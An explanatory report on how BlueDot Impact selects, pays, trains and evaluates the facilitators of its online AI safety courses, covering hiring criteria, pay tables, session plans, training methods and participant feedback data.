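# How BlueDot Impact recruits, trains and evaluates the facilitators of its AI safety courses

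## Who leads the discussions on BlueDot's courses?

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety (keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm) and related subjects such as AI governance and biosecurity. Participants read the material on their own, then discuss it by video in a small group, or cohort, led by a facilitator. Facilitators take on one or more cohorts for the length of a course, sometimes alongside a full-time job, and BlueDot pays them by the session.

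### From a Cambridge seminar to four courses

BlueDot Impact's *About us* traces the organisation's beginnings to reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. That summer Cambridge Effective Altruism (Cambridge EA), the local branch of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, ran an online seminar programme called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Cambridge EA counted 170 participants and 30 facilitators in the summer round. It offered two tracks in the next round, in early 2022: alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and governance (policy and institutions). Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind research engineer who had moved to OpenAI, designed the alignment curriculum.

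The team behind those rounds founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. BlueDot said in its launch announcement that a separate organisation would let the team focus solely on the courses. It ran the alignment and governance courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals, and later moved them to its own site. By its own figures, it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and the total had passed 10,000 by 2026. It moved its headquarters to San Francisco that year.

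In November 2026 BlueDot Impact was taking applications for four cohort-based courses: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. Most people start with AGI Strategy and then specialise. That course has five units. For each unit, participants spend three hours reading and writing and then join around eight peers for a two-hour Zoom meeting, according to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*. They can take the units on five days in one week or over five weeks. Technical AI Safety follows the same pattern with six units. Frontier AI Governance also has six units, but participants prepare for four to five hours before each two-hour discussion.

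The older courses were much longer. BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses* describes an eight-week learning phase of readings and discussions, followed by a four-week phase in which participants worked on their own projects. The current courses still have two-hour discussions and small cohorts.

### The facilitator's job

Unlike a lecture audience, a BlueDot cohort has already read the material when it meets, and it uses the meeting to work out what to make of it. BlueDot Impact says these discussions are for clearing up uncertainties, debating opinions and forming relationships, as well as for holding people to the reading. The facilitator asks questions, keeps the debate productive and supplies knowledge of the field where the group lacks it.

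Facilitators do not need to know the answer to every question. AI Safety Fundamentals told applicants that when earlier facilitators could not answer a participant's question on the spot, they had often learned something by looking it up. BlueDot trains facilitators and gives them a plan for each session, which they may adapt, so they do not have to design lessons themselves.

Facilitators are also partly recruiters for the field, and this side of their work has grown. In *Facilitator Training*, BlueDot Impact expects them to help participants build relationships and find ways to contribute to the field after the course. In its current recruitment notice, it also seeks a "talent scout" who spots the most promising people in a cohort, mentors them one to one and introduces them to others.

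BlueDot has also had two grades of facilitator since 2024. Standard facilitators take one or two cohorts, while Teaching Fellows take five to ten on part-time to full-time contracts and help improve the course. BlueDot now promises applicants to its Frontier AI Governance course that every cohort will have a Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance (BlueDot Impact, *Frontier AI Governance*).

### How BlueDot chooses them

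The requirements were low at first. For the January to March 2022 round, Cambridge EA wanted people who were excited and knowledgeable about alignment or governance, knew at least half of the readings or concepts in one of the curricula well enough to summarise them, and had about four hours a week to spare. They didn't need experience leading discussions.

AI Safety Fundamentals set firmer requirements for its later courses. Applicants had to know the curriculum, speak fluent English and own reliable equipment for video calls. They also needed current or past experience working in a relevant area, such as machine learning research, public policy or corporate governance. It was a bonus to have knowledge of the field beyond the curriculum, contacts in the field, past safety research or experience with active learning, a style of teaching in which learners do something with the material instead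 of listening to it. Skill at asking questions and moderating a discussion was also a bonus for these applicants, but BlueDot required it of Teaching Fellows.

BlueDot asks for much more in its current notice, *Facilitate our courses*. It now requires knowledge that goes "well beyond our curriculum" and experience in research, governance or field-building (work to enlarge the community around a subject). Candidates should lead by asking questions, adapt to the cohort during the discussion and see the role as a way to influence how AI develops. It also helps if they have written publicly, have a record of teaching complex topics or are someone whose opinion others ask for.

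Under the heading "What Doesn't Work", BlueDot says it wants to avoid applicants who treat facilitation as easy side income, prefer lecturing to discussion, have no direct experience in AI safety or governance, or cannot challenge participants and push their thinking forward. The list is unusually blunt for a job notice, which suggests that BlueDot has encountered each of these kinds of applicant.

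The notice has no date, but its present wording must come from 2026. In it, BlueDot lists San Francisco as its headquarters and reports 22 staff and 12,000 people trained, slightly more than on its history page. The notice was still live in December 2026. An earlier copy, BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator*, has the same criteria, so the stricter requirements are older than the current wording.

BlueDot promises people who apply for AGI Strategy that "an AI safety expert" will facilitate all discussions. Given the criteria, that is a fair but loose description of the people BlueDot is looking for. Someone whose experience is in helping other people enter the field could qualify under field-building without having done any safety research.

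BlueDot has directly tested whether candidates for Teaching Fellow can run a discussion, which is hard to judge from criteria on paper. BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance*, a notice for a start in January 2025, describes a written application of under 20 minutes, then a 30-minute interview in which the candidate hosted a practice session and the interviewers played the participants. BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment* sets out the same exercise. It is a sensible test because it is likely to reveal a habit of lecturing, which a written application can easily miss. But half an hour with interviewers who know the material is very different from several weeks with strangers who may not have done the reading.

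BlueDot may have added the practice session later. Its *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, from mid-2024, lists a 40-minute interview and reference checks but mentions no role-play. For standard facilitators, BlueDot has publicly described only an application form, on the AI Safety Fundamentals site and in the current notice. It has not said publicly whether they must also run a practice session.

### What the work pays

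Cambridge EA paid a flat £800 in early 2022. At four hours a week for eight weeks, that comes to £25 an hour.

On the AI Safety Fundamentals courses BlueDot paid by the unit. The rate was £80 for each discussion in the learning phase and for each unit of facilitator training, and £60 for the icebreaker and each meeting in the project phase, which took less time. A facilitator with one cohort therefore earned:

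- £240 for three training units
- £60 for one icebreaker
- £640 for eight discussions
- £240 for four project meetings

A facilitator's first cohort therefore paid £1,180, including the training. Nobody trains twice for the same course, so each further cohort paid £940, and ten cohorts paid £9,640 in total. AI Safety Fundamentals did not date these rates, but they match the £4,900 to £9,600 that BlueDot offered Teaching Fellows in mid-2024 and the pay table for January 2025, so they applied for at least that period.

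BlueDot used data from earlier facilitators to calculate an hourly equivalent of £27 to £40, but its own workload estimate implies £16. In the learning phase, it expected a facilitator to spend five hours a week on each £80 unit, with two hours for refreshing their knowledge of the curriculum, two for the discussion and one for everything else. To earn £27 to £40 an hour, a facilitator has to finish a unit in two to three hours, which is the weekly time per cohort that BlueDot told Teaching Fellows to expect. The advertised range therefore fits someone who knows the readings well and spreads the preparation over several cohorts. A newcomer with a single cohort probably earned much less per hour.

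BlueDot Impact now sets its rates in dollars, and pays facilitators $250 a session for their first cohort. This assumes three hours of preparation and two of discussion, at $50 an hour. It pays $150 a session for each additional cohort, enough for the discussion and one more hour of work, because the preparation is mostly done. A facilitator with two cohorts on the five-session AGI Strategy course therefore earns $2,000, with $1,250 for the first and $750 for the second.

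| Course or round | First cohort | Each further cohort |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, early 2022 | £800 | no rate given |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, 2024 to January 2025 | £1,180 | £940 |
| AGI Strategy, 2026 (5 sessions) | $1,250 | $750 |
| Technical AI Safety or Biosecurity, 2026 (6 sessions) | $1,500 | $900 |

BlueDot pays facilitators an extra $50 for each one-to-one mentoring call with a standout participant, up to four calls per cohort. The $50 also covers preparation, follow-up introductions and a short report. In the earlier copy of the notice, BlueDot valued mentoring at one full session, $250. A facilitator who leads two AGI Strategy cohorts and holds every mentoring call would now earn $2,400. The total can be lower because BlueDot sometimes disbands or reshuffles cohorts with poor attendance and adjusts the pay to match.

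In its 2022 call, Cambridge EA treated £800 as roughly $1,000. At that rate, the old fee of £80 per discussion was worth $100, compared with $250 now for a first cohort. The old fee for a whole course, £1,180, would be about $1,475, which is more than AGI Strategy pays for one cohort, so the course fee has hardly changed and may have fallen slightly. But the old fee covered 14 weeks, while the new one covers about 25 hours of work. The lower rate for extra cohorts is also new, as the old scheme paid the same per discussion for a tenth cohort as for a first.

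One set of figures does not fit either scheme. *Teaching Fellow, AI Safety*, BlueDot Impact's notice for five-day courses, gives the old sterling table as pay "for each week", with £4,940 for five cohorts. Five cohorts meeting daily for one to two hours make at most 50 hours of discussion, so the pay would be almost £99 an hour even at 50 hours, not counting preparation time. The same notice advertises £27 to £40 an hour. The table is most likely left over from the 14-week courses.

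### Volunteers and recent alumni?

BlueDot's facilitators have been paid in every round whose terms are public, starting with the 2022 call, before BlueDot existed, although they are commonly described as volunteers who recently took the course themselves. The 2021 rounds are less clear. Cambridge EA mentions that summer's 30 facilitators but no fee, so volunteers may have staffed the earliest cohorts. BlueDot Impact also named no fee when it invited facilitators for the February 2023 alignment course, but that invitation was only a line in an announcement for participants. Later notices use "volunteer" for a facilitator who offers to cover a colleague's discussion, which BlueDot also pays for.

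Part of the confusion may come from groups that use BlueDot's curricula without belonging to BlueDot. In its plans for 2024, BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups were doing so. It lets student societies, workplaces and friends run independent versions largely without permission, and it does not pay the people who lead them (BlueDot Impact, 2026). Many of those leaders are probably volunteers. The leader of an official local cohort, by contrast, must have facilitated for BlueDot before or have deep knowledge of the field, and receives the normal rate of pay.

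None of BlueDot's published criteria, from 2022 to the present, requires a facilitator to have taken the course. The early rules still suited alumni, since someone who had just finished one round would easily have known half the readings for the next. The later requirement to be familiar with the curriculum also favoured alumni, as long as they had relevant work experience. BlueDot's stated preference is for people who have led discussions. Its 2024 notices for Teaching Fellows, including *AI Governance Teaching Fellow*, listed having facilitated a BlueDot course as an advantage, and past facilitators can now use a shorter application form.

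BlueDot does not publish the share of its facilitators who are alumni. Any such figure would need careful interpretation, because BlueDot uses "alumni" broadly. Its event listing *Navigating AI Futures* describes a former facilitator of the governance course as one of BlueDot's alumni.

BlueDot's current criteria especially disadvantage recent graduates. AGI Strategy is for people who are new to working on AI safety, and someone whose only background is having just finished it lacks the direct experience that BlueDot now requires. Someone who took a course in 2022 and has worked in the field since would be a strong candidate, and there may be many such people. BlueDot does recruit among its graduates. It directs people who complete Frontier AI Governance to its facilitator openings if they are interested in teaching.

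## How are facilitators trained, and what do their guides tell them to do?

BlueDot chooses facilitators mainly for their knowledge of the subject and trains them to run discussions. The training takes roughly five to eight hours in the versions whose length is public. Facilitators get most of their week-to-week guidance from session plans, which are shared documents of timed activities and prompts that a cohort works through when it meets.

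### The training since 2023

In 2023, BlueDot brought in Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, two academics with long experience of teaching and facilitation, to revise its existing facilitator training. *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills* describes their version, which ran in January and February. The training consisted of two 90-minute online sessions a week apart, with one to two hours of reading or written exercises before each. The trainees knew their subject but needed some skill in teaching and handling a group.

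AI Safety Fundamentals later told applicants to expect two weeks of training before the course began, with two hours of independent study and a two-hour group discussion hosted by BlueDot staff each week. That makes eight hours, compared with five to seven in early 2023. But BlueDot paid for three units of training, so the programme may have taken longer than two weeks.

BlueDot Impact continued to support facilitators during the course through optional check-ins and a shared Slack channel. For the governance course whose training started on 21 July 2024, it also suggested, only as ideas at that stage, that Teaching Fellows could give each other feedback and mentor new facilitators.

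BlueDot Impact still has a facilitator training course on its site in 2026. The course's stated purpose is to teach "the theory and practical skills required to facilitate engaging and effective discussions", and BlueDot hopes facilitators will find the skills useful elsewhere. The unit on running sessions, *Facilitating Sessions*, has 45 minutes of core material: a facilitator's handbook, a guide to questioning techniques for teachers, a piece on facilitating learning and a list of frequently asked questions. Optional readings cover active learning, difficult behaviour in groups and the difference between an instructor and a facilitator.

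Anyone can use the readings, exercises and session plans from this training. BlueDot Impact (2026) offers them to groups that run their own versions of its courses, but it does not train those groups' facilitators itself.

It is less clear what BlueDot requires of its own facilitators now. In its recent notice, BlueDot looks for people who want to develop their skills "with our support" but does not mention compulsory training. The notice lists pay for sessions and mentoring but not for training, which the older scheme did pay for. Live training may have become shorter or optional. It has probably not disappeared, because BlueDot was still hiring people to run it in 2026. Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, a recruiter's listing, includes training more than 40 active facilitators among the job's duties.

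### Practice, feedback and the APPLES cycle

In March 2023 Saeri and Noetel decided to offer similar training to organisers of effective altruism groups and events in Australia and New Zealand. They adapted much of the structure and content from BlueDot's programme and lengthened the two workshops to two hours each. They also published a fuller account of their version, which is the best public description of how they teach.

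Trainees learned mostly by facilitating in front of each other. In one exercise, a trainee led a discussion of common ways facilitation fails, while the others took part as an ordinary group and added notes to a shared online whiteboard. After about 15 minutes, the facilitator spent a few minutes writing about their own performance while the others wrote feedback on it. In a 40-minute exercise, one trainee spent 15 minutes leading the group's criticism of an existing learning activity, another led its redesign, and then everyone gave both of them feedback.

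This kind of practice is popular elsewhere. The *Group Discussion Facilitator Training Guide*, from a separate effective altruism training, reports that 80 of 82 respondents named the role play and the discussion afterwards as the most valuable part. The other two chose a presentation on common pitfalls. Such a clear preference is a reason not to teach facilitation mainly by lecture, although people can enjoy an exercise without learning much from it.

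Saeri and Noetel also taught a cycle called APPLES, which they adapted from *Mastering Facilitation* (2020). The facilitator:

- **asks** a question
- **pauses** so that people can think
- **picks** someone to answer
- **listens** to the answer
- **elaborates** on what the person said
- **summarises** what the group has contributed

Suppose a cohort is discussing whether good AI systems will protect people from bad ones. The facilitator asks what would have to be true for that to work, waits ten seconds, and picks Ana, who has not spoken yet. Ana suggests that a company could use one model to check another. The facilitator listens until Ana has finished, then elaborates by pointing out that the checker would have to catch mistakes the other model misses. She asks whether anyone doubts that it could. Ben replies that two models trained in the same way might share the same blind spots. The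 facilitator sums up by saying that the group thinks this defence could work only if the two models fail in different ways. She can then start the cycle again by asking how a company would test whether they do.

Saeri and Noetel made the cycle less strict than the original and built it around the question "What is our purpose right now?" The answer affects each step. A facilitator who wants to bring out disagreement might pick someone likely to object, while one who wants to check that everyone understood the reading might pick the quietest person.

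They mention APPLES only in connection with the adapted course. BlueDot's 2023 training may have included it, since the two courses shared so much, but no public document from BlueDot shows that it did. The current unit on running sessions covers questioning but doesn't mention APPLES. BlueDot's session plans include some of the same steps, such as a few minutes of silent writing before people speak, but these are common in teaching and could have come from elsewhere.

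### How well did the adapted course work?

Fourteen people expressed interest in the adapted course, and Saeri and Noetel invited 11 of them. Nine completed a survey before the course and seven completed one afterwards. Trainees' average confidence across five areas of facilitation rose by about 0.5 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise in managing participants and the smallest in asking questions. The median trainee rated the course "very helpful", and five of the seven gave it a nine or ten out of ten when asked how likely they were to recommend it.

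When Saeri and Noetel followed up three months later, trainees reported listening more actively, summarising more and checking that they had understood people. They also said that more people were joining in at their events, and some had tried less structured formats. There was little sign of any effect on the wider effective altruism community.

These results are encouraging for a small course, but they cannot show that BlueDot's training works. The trainees were community organisers who had asked for help with facilitation, whereas BlueDot was training subject experts to lead a fixed curriculum. Saeri and Noetel were evaluating their own course and had no comparison group. They compared the average of nine people with the average of seven, so part of the rise could be due to who dropped out of the survey. Most importantly, they measured the trainees' confidence, and nobody watched the trainees'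 later discussions to see whether they had improved. Confidence rose least for asking questions, the skill that BlueDot treats as central to the job.

Saeri and Noetel themselves doubt that the method is easy to scale. Some trainees said the most valuable part was an atmosphere in which they felt safe to fail, hear criticism and try again. If that atmosphere matters as much as Saeri and Noetel suspect, an organisation would have to choose the setting, the trainees and the trainers with care. This is a problem for BlueDot's online materials, because a local group can download the exercises but still has to find someone who can make people comfortable performing badly in front of each other.

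### Inside a session plan

BlueDot's session plans are detailed enough that a facilitator could run a session with little preparation, though BlueDot expects them to prepare. BlueDot's *Template Session Plan* covers the March 2024 AI alignment course, and BlueDot replaced it with an updated set that June. Facilitators copied each session's activities into their cohort's own document. They were asked to do this just before the meeting, because BlueDot often improved the plans during the course.

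Session 2, on the question of what AI safety is, lasted 110 minutes:

| Starts at | Minutes | What the cohort does |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 5 | Everyone writes down questions about the readings |
| 0:05 | 2 | Everyone reads and comments on the others' questions |
| 0:07 | 8 | The group discusses the main ones |
| 0:15 | 5 | Everyone votes on statements about AI |
| 0:20 | 10 | Pairs discuss where their votes differ |
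| 0:30 | 15 | The group discusses what the pairs found |
| 0:45 | 3 | Everyone writes down one takeaway |
| 0:50 | 5 | Break |
| 0:55 | 2 | The facilitator explains the next exercise |
| 0:57 | 7 | In pairs, one person teaches the other a case study |
| 1:04 | 7 | The same pairs swap roles |
| 1:11 | 21 | Learners explain to the group what they were taught |
| 1:35 | 5 | Everyone writes down takeaways and feedback |
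| 1:40 | 5 | The group reflects on the session |

The activities add up to 100 minutes, which leaves ten for overruns and for moving people in and out of breakouts, the parts of the meeting held in pairs. The whole group talks together for 49 minutes and the pairs talk for 24. The plan gives the facilitator only two minutes for explanation, to cover the rules of an exercise, and sets aside no time for a lecture.

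The vote starts 15 minutes into the session. Participants record how far they agree with six statements, such as "AIs will compete with humans for resources" and "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs". BlueDot encourages them to follow their gut response, and the facilitator can add two more statements based on the questions the cohort has just raised. In the breakout, each pair looks for differences in its votes and the beliefs behind them. When everyone returns, the facilitator asks one or two people to summarise what their pair discussed, then opens the discussion to the group.

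Voting only works well if people disagree. Adam Jones (2024) reported in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that participants in the lead cohorts agreed too much. Lead cohorts are groups that run each session early so that BlueDot can correct the plan for everyone else. BlueDot tried different statements during the week, but Jones still thought they needed to be more controversial. The agreement is not surprising, since participants had all chosen to take a course on AI alignment and had just read the same material.

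At 0:55, participants start an exercise called teach-swap-explain. Before the meeting, each participant researches an example of an AI system that did something its developers did not want. In the breakout, one person teaches their example to a partner who studied a different one. The partner asks questions until they can explain from memory what the system was supposed to do, what it did instead, and what kind of failure it was. The failure is outer misalignment if the developers gave the system the wrong goal, and inner misalignment if they gave it the right goal but it learned a different one.

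After seven minutes, the facilitator messages all the breakout rooms to tell people to swap roles. Once the group is back together, the facilitator picks two to four learners to explain their partner's example to everyone. The partner says whether the summary was accurate and adds anything important that was left out. The group then briefly discusses the example.

The exercises make it hard to stay passive, because everyone has to teach, and everyone has to listen closely in case they have to repeat what they heard. BlueDot asks the teachers not to look at their notes, since recalling something from memory helps people learn it. According to Jones, participants consistently named these exercises among their favourites and said the exercises gave them a reason to prepare. The exercises went less well when someone had not prepared thoroughly, presumably because that person's partner then had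 nothing to learn.

BlueDot also used less conventional activities, such as a role play in session 1. The cohort spent 20 minutes planning how to respond to news that a company would release a powerful AI model within 24 hours. The facilitator then revealed that North Korea had stolen the model, and the cohort had to plan again. Most participants found the role play engaging, though some doubted that the scenario was realistic. BlueDot changed the scenario and gave facilitators more guidance on answering questions about it.

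### Ask for improvements, not just criticism

Jones also thought discussions were more productive when prompts asked people for solutions, as in "how could you improve" a proposal, than when they asked only why a technique might fail or whether a proposal would be useful. Jones based this on running one course in 2024 and did not measure it.

The judgement is still plausible. A group can answer "why might this fail?" by naming one flaw, and "would this be useful?" with a yes or no. To improve a proposal, people have to find a flaw, suggest a fix and consider whether the fix would work. Newcomers may also find it easier to offer an idea than to say a professional researcher is wrong.

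Session 4 of the same course, for example, covers AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judge decides which is right. Participants spend four minutes listing ways to extend the method, including ideas that seem simple or obvious. In pairs, they then choose the most promising of their own ideas, work out how to test them and ask why they might not work.

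Jones describes these timings as guidelines, and BlueDot now tells facilitators in its training that they can lengthen or shorten activities to suit their cohort.

### One facilitator's rules

The session plans, which date from 2024, don't cover many smaller decisions, such as what to do when someone talks for five minutes. Chris, who facilitates BlueDot's biosecurity course, covers these in *How I facilitate*, a post on its blog. The post is undated but was online by August 2026.

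The post is personal advice, not BlueDot policy. Chris offers it as a starting point for new facilitators who are developing their own style, and presents the rules to participants as defaults that the group can change. BlueDot published the post, which suggests that it approves of the general approach, but nothing in the post requires other facilitators to do the same. In the 2024 alignment course, participants instead spent three minutes suggesting their own norms and seven minutes agreeing on a shortlist.

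Much of the advice is about preparation. Chris sends a reminder two days before each session and asks participants which part of the exercises they are preparing, so that they don't all choose the same one. Chris also writes model answers beforehand and refines them after the session. A facilitator who has already worked out an answer can challenge what participants say more constructively, but may also start steering the group towards that answer. Chris puts the word "correct" in quotation marks when referring to model answers, which is probably right because so many questions in the field are still open.

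In the first session Chris explains how the course site and shared documents work, having once had participants who still could not find the site in session 3. The main norms are:

- Cameras stay on, and people join from a computer in a place where they can speak freely.
- Microphones stay unmuted so that people can respond quickly, unless there is noise or an echo.
- People raise a virtual hand to speak, and those who have not spoken yet sometimes go first.

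When someone has been speaking for one to two minutes, Chris raises a virtual hand, which means that they should finish within two sentences or 30 seconds, whichever is shorter. If they carry on, Chris steps in, briefly summarises the point and passes to someone else. Participants hear about this rule in the first session, so the raised hand is less likely to feel like a personal rebuke. The rule also means that the facilitator doesn't have to decide, while someone is talking, whether interrupting would be rude.

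The strictest rule is for people who have not prepared. Chris used to let them stay as silent listeners, on the understanding that they would prepare for the next session, but they still disrupted the discussion and often turned up unprepared again. Chris now asks near the start of the session whether anyone has not prepared, and kindly asks those people to reschedule. Chris also asks them to send a message about what got in the way and whether BlueDot could change anything to help.

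Sending unprepared people away makes sense for exercises like teach-swap-explain, where one unprepared person spoils the activity for two, though it seems harsh on a course that wants to keep its participants. It also depends on having another session to send them to. The 2024 alignment course let participants join a different cohort for a week, so those who missed a meeting could still cover the topic. Rescheduling is harder on a course that meets on five consecutive days, and a reminder two days ahead would arrive before the previous session had taken place. The rule also relies on people admitting that they have not done the reading, which some presumably won't do.

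## How does BlueDot learn whether a facilitator is doing well?

BlueDot collects a lot of feedback on its courses, but most of it is about the readings and the session plans. It has not published a survey question for participants to rate their facilitator, or the score at which it would coach, rehire or drop someone. Its notices for facilitators, such as *Why facilitate?*, cover selection, support and pay. BlueDot may well have ratings that it keeps private.

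Before BlueDot existed, Cambridge EA asked participants to rate their facilitators, and the average in the summer 2021 round was 8.41 out of ten. Only 83 people filled in the form, about three for each facilitator, so the average is a better measure of the programme as a whole than of any one facilitator.

### Comments in the session document

The quickest feedback comes from the comments participants leave in their cohort's document at the end of each session. In the 2024 alignment courses, BlueDot staff reviewed these comments and used them to revise the session plans. Facilitators could also suggest improvements in a Slack channel, according to *Template Session Plans* (2024).

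Comments like these are useful for finding problems with an activity. In March 2024, for example, an online tool for exploring the inner workings of an AI model confused some participants. Jones reports that most of the confusion disappeared after BlueDot explained the tool better and reordered the activities.

The document is a bad place to criticise the facilitator, because the whole cohort can read it and the facilitator is on the call. A participant who thinks the facilitator talks too much will probably write about the readings instead.

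Chris, the biosecurity facilitator whose rules appear above, gets around this by pasting an anonymous feedback link into the reflection part of the document. For anything urgent, Chris prefers a tagged comment so that someone can fix the problem quickly. This is one facilitator's habit, and the answers presumably go to Chris, not BlueDot. The link helps facilitators who want to improve, but those who don't want criticism can leave it out. In a group of six, people may also recognise each other's complaints, which limits anonymity.

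BlueDot has an anonymous form for reporting breaches of its code of conduct. BlueDot Impact's *Policies* gives examples of breaches, including name-calling and telling someone they are not good enough to be on the programme. The form could alert BlueDot to an abusive facilitator, but people are unlikely to use it to report dull sessions.

### Recordings of lead cohorts

BlueDot staff can also watch sessions. Jones (2024) reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the first lead cohort of the March 2024 course met on 27 February, five days before the official start. Staff then reviewed some of the lead cohorts' recordings. A reviewer can use a recording to check how long the facilitator talks, who never speaks and which questions get people arguing, without relying on anyone's memory.

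The recordings also drew attention to bad sound, which participants on earlier courses had complained about. BlueDot published advice on audio and offered to reimburse participants up to £30 each for better microphones. Seven people claimed a total of £261.39. The sound in lead cohorts seemed to improve afterwards, though Jones found it hard to say how much the scheme had helped. Bad sound can ruin a session that a facilitator is running well, and a low survey rating would not show that the sound was the cause.

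BlueDot reviews recordings of lead cohorts, mainly to correct the session plan. It has described no similar review of ordinary cohorts, so it may never watch a facilitator who leads only those. Facilitators of lead cohorts also have a harder job than the others, because they use the plan before BlueDot has fixed it.

### Thousands of ratings for the readings

BlueDot has much better numbers for readings. Its course site asks participants to rate each reading out of five and lets them add a written comment. On the March 2024 course, BlueDot received 8,400 ratings, with an average of 4.27. Core readings, which everyone is expected to complete, received 6,118 of these and averaged 4.35. Participants rated videos higher than the other formats.

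With this many ratings, BlueDot can easily spot the weaker readings. The four least popular averaged between 3.7 and 3.9. BlueDot dropped one of them, an article about the chip company Nvidia, and publicly asked for better introductions to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. It had already looked for replacements for the others but found nothing better.

The ratings still need interpretation. One participant gave a reading one star for its usefulness to them personally but said the advice was good. Very low ratings came about equally from people who found the material too easy and people who found it too hard, which Jones took as a sign that the level was about right. During the course, the ratings also did not sync properly with the tools BlueDot used to design it, so Jones had to export them and review them by hand.

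Session plans fall somewhere between readings and facilitators. BlueDot has summarised participants' written comments on them by theme, without reporting average scores. Comments on the plans for the learning phase were very positive, and those on the plans for the project phase were slightly less so.

### The end-of-course survey

At the end of the March 2024 course, BlueDot sent a survey and a reminder to everyone it had accepted, including people who had dropped out. It asked what they found most valuable and what wasn't great. Jones grouped the answers to the first question by theme:

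| What people valued | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Readings and exercises | 63% |
| Group discussions | 50% |
| Interactions with other participants | 24% |
| Knowledgeable and friendly facilitators | 20% |
| Completing an independent project | 15% |
| Feeling part of a community | 9% |
| Career guidance | 7% |

The 20% leaves out anyone who thought their facilitator was excellent but chose to write about the readings, so it is not an approval rating. Facilitators also deserve some credit for the 50% for group discussions, since they run them. One participant praised a facilitator for making the group think through its own questions before answering them, which is close to what BlueDot trains facilitators to do.

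None of the complaints that Jones lists is about facilitators, though the list includes themes from as few as 1% of responses. Technical problems with the course site appeared in 16% of responses, while 2% mentioned rushed sessions and another 2% mentioned poor attendance by other participants. BlueDot responded to the complaint about rushing by cutting less important parts of activities.

That is good news about the facilitators as a group, but a few could still be bad. If one of a course's 30 cohorts had a poor facilitator, its members would make up only about 3% of participants. Some of them would drop out and ignore the survey, and others would use their answer to complain about something else, such as the website.

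### What participants praised in a facilitator

The most detailed evidence about facilitators' behaviour comes from interviews on the June 2024 alignment course. Following up on feedback about its discussion sessions, BlueDot Impact interviewed people with different levels of technical background to learn what made the sessions valuable and engaging.

Participants liked facilitators who let a good discussion run over a little and cut a weaker one short. They also appreciated having time to think before speaking, and clear summaries that made people feel heard and helped everyone else follow. Thinking time and summaries are both steps in the APPLES cycle, although the interviews did not test the cycle.

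Several of the other behaviours made it easier for people to take part:

- running an icebreaker that made it feel safe to say something wrong
- asking a question directly to someone who had not spoken for a while
- encouraging people who had not understood the technical material
- commenting on what people wrote in the session document and in their project proposals
- answering questions on Slack between sessions

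Participants also wanted facilitators to challenge them. One facilitator, for example, agreed that AI companies were making a claim, then asked whether the participant thought it was true. Deep knowledge of the subject impressed participants too, especially when a facilitator could suggest a relevant paper during a discussion. Some participants needed the facilitator to answer questions that nobody else in the cohort could. This supports BlueDot's decision to recruit people who know more than the curriculum covers.

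In the less active sessions, participants and facilitators sometimes ignored the instructions, and some people were reluctant to offer answers. It is hard to tell from an interview how much of this was the facilitator's fault, because even a good facilitator can fail to get a quiet cohort talking.

The interviews leave out the people most likely to have had a bad experience, such as anyone who left in week 2 because the facilitator lectured for an hour. BlueDot invited several participants who had dropped out, but none replied, so everyone it interviewed had finished the learning phase. The list of good behaviours is still useful for training, but it is much weaker evidence of how often facilitators behave in these ways or of what makes people leave.

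### One complete loop, from feedback to training

Feedback led to a change in how BlueDot trains facilitators. While reviewing lead cohort recordings and comments in session documents from March 2024, Jones noticed that smaller cohorts wanted more whole-group discussion, while larger cohorts wanted more breakouts. Jones had seen the same pattern on other BlueDot courses, particularly the one on pandemics.

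In a 20-minute discussion, each person has an average of five minutes to speak in a group of four, but just over two in a group of nine. Splitting into pairs gives everyone ten minutes, so breakouts add more speaking time per person in a large cohort. A small cohort gives up less by staying together, and everyone hears every point of view.

No single timetable would have suited both, so BlueDot's facilitator training gave more explicit advice on adjusting timings and mentioned this common preference.

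Feedback from the next course did not clearly show whether the change helped. People interviewed on the June 2024 alignment course liked breakouts and did not ask for fewer, though some found them less helpful for very technical ideas that neither person in a pair understood. In its review of the whole course, BlueDot Impact reported that a few people wanted longer or more breakouts, while others wanted shorter or fewer. These conflicting requests are a good reason to let facilitators decide. BlueDot did not publish a comparison of sessions before and after the change, so it is unclear whether facilitators acted on the new advice.

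### Why one cohort's ratings are weak evidence

BlueDot could add a question asking participants to rate their facilitator out of five. The ratings would not be much use for judging a facilitator who has led only one cohort.

Suppose Ruth and Dan each lead one cohort of six, and each participant rates their facilitator. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so they typically differ from the average by about that much. Ratings within a cohort have a correlation of 0.2, because its members share the same experience. If two people dominate every discussion, or the meeting is late at night for half the group, everyone may give a lower rating. Six ratings from one cohort therefore contain less information than six ratings from people in different cohorts.

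The standard error measures how far an average is likely to be from the one that Ruth or Dan would get over a very large number of cohorts. For *n* ratings with standard deviation *s* and correlation *r*, it is:

*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*)

In this case that is 0.8 × √(2 / 6), or about 0.46 points. Without the correlation, it would be 0.33.

If Ruth averages 4.5 and Dan averages 4.0, Dan could easily still be the better facilitator, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.65, which is larger than the gap. If each led eight such cohorts, that standard error would fall to about 0.23, and the same half-point gap would be fairly good evidence that participants preferred Ruth.

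These figures are hypothetical, but a Teaching Fellow with eight cohorts could reach this level in one course, whereas a standard facilitator with two cohorts at a time would need four. BlueDot would therefore learn less from the ratings of standard facilitators, whom it already knows least about.

In a cohort of six, one unhappy participant can also take a facilitator from a perfect score to an ordinary one, since five ratings of 5 and one of 1 average 4.3. On the March 2024 course, most of the very low reading ratings that had nothing to do with difficulty came from one participant. Their ratings hardly mattered among 8,400, but if they had rated their facilitator the same way in a cohort of six, they could have made the facilitator look bad.

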